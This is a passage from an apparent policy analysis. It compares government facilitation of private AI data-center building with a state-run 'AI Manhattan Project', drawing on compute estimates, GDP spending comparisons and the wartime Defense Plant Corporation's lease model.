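If the government instead paid companies a tenth of the cost of each campus, the same money would subsidize 33 GW, but companies would have built most of that anyway. The grants would add as much capacity as the state-run project if a tenth of the subsidized capacity would not have been built without them. Bartik's range for ordinary business incentives is 2% to 25%, at which the grants would add 0.7 to 8.3 GW. Both approaches would also use some chips that would otherwise have gone to other data centers.

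Faster grid connections cost the Treasury almost nothing and add 3.8 GW by 2030 in the middle estimate. Facilitation therefore adds more total capacity per public dollar than a state-run project if it starts with grid rules and permits. Grants add about as much capacity per public dollar as a state-run project, but with a state-run project the government would own the campus.

The result is different if the aim is the largest single training run. A state-run project could put all 7 million H100-equivalents in one place, while grants spread over 33 campuses would not make any of them much bigger. But large sites take two years or more to build, so the state campus would open in 2029 at the earliest. By then, the largest private sites would also have grown.

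### Money, staff and permits

| | Facilitation | State-run project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly from investors | From Congress, usually one year at a time |
| Contracting | Companies negotiate as they like | Federal purchasing rules apply unless Congress waives them |
| Hiring | Companies set their own pay | Federal pay limits apply, but contractors can pay more |
| Permits | Towns and states can refuse | Mostly free of local control, but needs a federal environmental review |
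| Chips | Split among competitors | One project can hold them all |
| Change of government | Support may end, but the campuses remain | Congress or a new president can cut the project |

In recent years, private companies have gained much more experience than the government in building at this scale. In June 2022, the most expensive AI computing cluster was a government machine, the $200 million Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Three years later, it was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it finished a data center in 122 days after being told to expect 24 months.

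Hiring may be the government's largest handicap. Epoch AI reports that Meta offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 and that Mark Zuckerberg personally courted some of them. A state-run project would probably have to hire through contractors, as the Manhattan Project did with the chemical company DuPont, which built and ran its plutonium reactors.

Large public projects can outlast a president. Apollo reached the Moon under Richard Nixon, eight years after John F. Kennedy proposed it. But NASA's budget had peaked in 1966, and the agency canceled the last planned landings. Facilitation is no safer from politics, since Trump revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure six months after it was issued. But a company with a half-built campus and a tenant can usually continue building after such a change.

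### Epoch AI's estimate of an "AI Manhattan Project"

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what a US national project could do by the end of 2027. They assumed that the project would have ample political support, and that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of gross domestic product (GDP) on it as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks.

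The result was estimated in two ways, both measured in calculations used for one training run. The first estimate assumed that the project would receive the same share of GDP as Apollo, about $244 billion a year, and spend 80% of that on hardware for three years. It also assumed that chip performance at a given price would improve by 30% a year. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^29 calculations.

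The second method, which extended the trend in Nvidia's US sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10^29 calculations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and around two years ahead of the private trend. The second method counts chips that companies were going to buy anyway, so most of the gain comes from combining those chips.

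Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, which looks low. Epoch AI's later Stargate estimates imply 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that rate the project would need about 12 GW. Berg and Ho seem to have scaled the power down because the chips would average 40% of their top speed, but a campus needs enough power for its peak demand.

For electricity, they pointed to 8.8 GW of gas plants that companies planned to open in 2027, and estimated that enough generation would cost about $8 billion. At the Portsmouth gas plant's cost per gigawatt, 7.4 GW would cost $27 billion. The project could still afford that, since its chips would cost far more than the power plants.

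The government could also take power from existing plants under the Defense Production Act. Local people would probably notice, because power prices have turned many voters against data centers over the past year and PJM's latest auction for the region fell 6.8 GW short. Berg and Ho thought people would barely notice, and calculated that enlarging a planned campus at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW would use about 6% of the state's generating capacity, or 2.9 GW.

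### What private companies have built since

If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2026 and the US share is still 72%, the country will have about 36 million. That is more than Berg and Ho expected a national project to have a year later. But their estimate counted only Nvidia chips, and some of the 36 million will not be installed yet, so companies are probably several months ahead of the estimate rather than a full year.

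No company has put nearly that many chips in one place. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, Hyperion could perform almost 3 × 10^28 calculations in 100 days, about a seventh of their figure for a national project. Developers can narrow the gap by training one model across several sites.

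The largest training run in Epoch AI's summer 2026 listing was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. If training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, a private company would reach a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations in the spring of 2029, about 15 months after the date Berg and Ho gave for a national project. Developers may be further along than this estimate, because they often keep such figures secret.

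The national project could no longer meet its date either. It would have needed to start buying chips in 2025. Even when the chips are ready, large jumps in training take time because developers first run smaller tests to find problems. Berg and Ho noted that GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected.

### Spending as a share of the economy

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Approximate amount per year |
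|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion at today's GDP |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion at today's GDP |
| US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking, early 2026 | 1.4% | Over $400 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | About 2.4% | $720–740 billion |

The last row overstates AI spending because it includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and projects abroad. The row above it is a better match for a US project, but is still nearly twice NASA's peak share. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, according to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*, far more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would spend in a year.

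The totals differ even more. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, according to Reuters figures reported by TechRadar. The four companies in the table spend that much in less than three weeks.

A new Manhattan Project would therefore add at most a sixth to what those companies already spend. It would also compete with them for memory chips and turbines, which would reduce the capacity it added. To match them, the government would need to spend about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

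### Plants that the government owned and companies ran

Government can also pay for a plant, keep ownership of it and let a company run it. The largest American example is the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), a government company that financed factories during the Second World War.

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft a year. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* explains that manufacturers feared military orders would stop long before new factories had paid for themselves. The government first tried methods much like today's facilitation. It offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a cheap loan for the full cost of an engine plant, but the company refused. It then promised to repay other companies' construction costs in 60 monthly installments, but they could not count on the money until they had finished building and obtained a certificate.

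Clifford Durr, a government lawyer, designed leases under which the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) owned the plant and took the risk that it would be worthless in peacetime, while the company leasing it took the risk of running it badly.

Notes to White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, give the terms of the first lease. The DPC bought $8 million of machinery for the carmaker Packard to build aircraft engines, and Packard paid $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the US government. Packard could later buy the machinery for the higher of two prices:

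- the cost, plus 4% a year in interest, minus 10% a year for wear
- the cost, plus 4% a year in interest, minus the rent already paid

Packard had an option to buy the machinery. If it had delivered 3,000 engines after four years, the first formula would have given a price of $6.1 million and the second $4.8 million, and Packard would have paid the higher amount.

The table compares the plant that each method financed. White gives the figures for loans and installments, and American Affairs the other two.

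| Wartime method | Closest form today | Plant financed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the DPC's parent agency | Federal loans | $0.3 billion |
| Repayment in installments | Purchase commitments | $0.3 billion |
| Write-off over five years | Tax relief | $6.5 billion |
| DPC ownership and lease | Public ownership with private operation | $9.2 billion |

American Affairs credits the DPC with roughly two-thirds of all new industrial capacity. White attributes that share of about $25 billion to the government as a whole, which leaves the DPC with a little over a third. The write-off total is also weak evidence of what the write-off caused, since companies could claim it for plants they would have built anyway.

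DPC staff often released money within 24 hours of an application, and by 1945 the corporation had paid for 2,300 projects in 46 states and overseas, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. It also ordered machine tools in bulk before any particular factory needed them, which gave toolmakers the confidence to expand. Its orders covered nearly half the machine tools made in the country from 1941 to 1945. A government could order gas turbines in the same way.

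But one powerful official could slow the work. Jesse Jones, who ran the DPC's parent agency, took over the negotiations for new aluminum plants in 1941 and proposed a deal that favored the existing monopoly, Alcoa. The controversy over its terms caused months of delay, and less than 10% of the planned capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Auditors later criticized the DPC for an "excessive disregard of cost" and found that it had never fully determined how much it had invested in each plant.

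Selling the plants was harder than building them. Time reported that Bethlehem Steel paid the full $22 million construction cost of government steelmaking equipment on Bethlehem's land, but that many people thought some war plants were worth as little as 25% of their cost. According to White's figures, by September 1947, two years after the war, the government had sold about $2.1 billion of the roughly $5.1 billion of DPC property it had put up for disposal.

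### A modern version for data centers

The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) existed because nobody expected enough peacetime demand for what its plants made. AI data centers have plenty of private customers, and companies such as Nvidia and Google already take on the risk that a site loses its tenant. Public ownership would mostly replace willing private investors.

If lenders did pull back, the DPC's leases would suit buildings and power supplies better than chips. With $100 billion, the government could build sites and buildings for 10 GW of capacity, and tenants could install roughly $200 billion of their own hardware. The government would own assets that last for decades, while the tenants would bear the loss in value as their chips aged. The plan for a government-owned gas plant at Portsmouth already resembles this arrangement.

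### The arguments for facilitation

The best argument for facilitation is that more private money is already available than Congress has ever offered a peacetime technology project. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. A handful of companies have kept paying for training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have raised what they lacked from investors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had argued that training would soon cost more than almost any company could afford, which was right about most companies.

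Private investment in AI data centers may not last. Slok points out that investment in telecom networks peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. Private spending on this scale can also displace other investment by raising borrowing costs, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). A state-run project of the same size would have that effect too, unless taxes funded it.

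Having several competing builders also limits the damage when one fails. Gas problems at OpenAI's New Mexico campus did not stop Amazon from expanding in Indiana, and developers are trying different chips and power supplies. A state-run project could pick one design and find out too late that it was a poor one. It might also cost more, as NASA's estimates for Falcon 9 suggest. But competition gives the country little protection against a memory shortage or a financial crash, because private builders rely on the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory and many of their debts depend on the same few companies.

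### The arguments for a state-run project

Only a state-run project could pool developers' chips; facilitation cannot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together had 6.1 million. A project that took over all five developers' chips would have had 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity was growing fourfold a year, so it would have reached that total on its own in about 11 months. Berg and Ho likewise estimated that pooling alone would gain about a year.

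The project would get this gain only once. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. If the other developers did the same, moving all of that share to research would gain another six months but end most of the revenue that pays for new chips.

Investors might also stop buying chips that the government could take. At $13,000 per H100-equivalent, an Apollo-sized budget would buy about 19 million a year, while the four big companies' 2026 budgets would buy up to 56 million if spent entirely on AI. A takeover that scared off private investors would therefore reduce the country's total capacity within a year or two, even though the project would have more capacity than any single company. The government could lower this risk by paying the owners a good price to rent their chips.

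Local refusals are a weaker argument for a state-run project. A federal project could ignore most zoning decisions, and the Manhattan Project forced homeowners off their land. But the government can also lease federal land to private developers, as it is doing at Paducah. A state-run campus would still need electricity, and an air permit if it burned gas.

Supporters of a state-run project also argue that it could build before revenue arrives, which private investors hesitate to do. Epoch AI notes that Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. But Congress has been more cautious than private investors. It has not yet approved the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure, while lenders have put tens of billions of dollars into data center campuses for companies that lose money.

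Some advocates care more about security than capacity. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, predicted that alarm about Chinese spying and military AI would push Washington toward a government project around 2026 or 2027. By early December 2026 the government had not started one, and Trump had ruled out nationalizing the companies. A single government site would be easier to guard, but a successful thief or saboteur would do more damage there. The government could also require strict security in its contracts and leases without owning any chips.

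### When a state-run project would do more

A collapse in private finance would strengthen the case for public ownership. If lenders withdrew after developers had spent $6 billion on a $10 billion site, the government could finish it for $4 billion. Nearly all of the capacity would be additional because nobody else was going to complete the site. Chips would also be cheaper. But if lenders had withdrawn because customers no longer wanted AI, the capacity would be worth little unless the government had a use for it.

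In a national emergency, control of existing chips would matter more than construction. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could cut off the supply of new ones. Faster permits would then produce data centers with no chips to put in them, while pooling existing chips could still give one project several times as much computing power as any company had. Even then, the government might not need to own the chips, because the Defense Production Act already lets it require companies to fill its orders first.

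If more states banned data centers, federal control would also become more useful, but private companies could still build on federal land. A full state-run project would have a clear advantage only if the government needed one very large or secret training run and was willing to give up some of the private investment that now pays for nearly all the chips.
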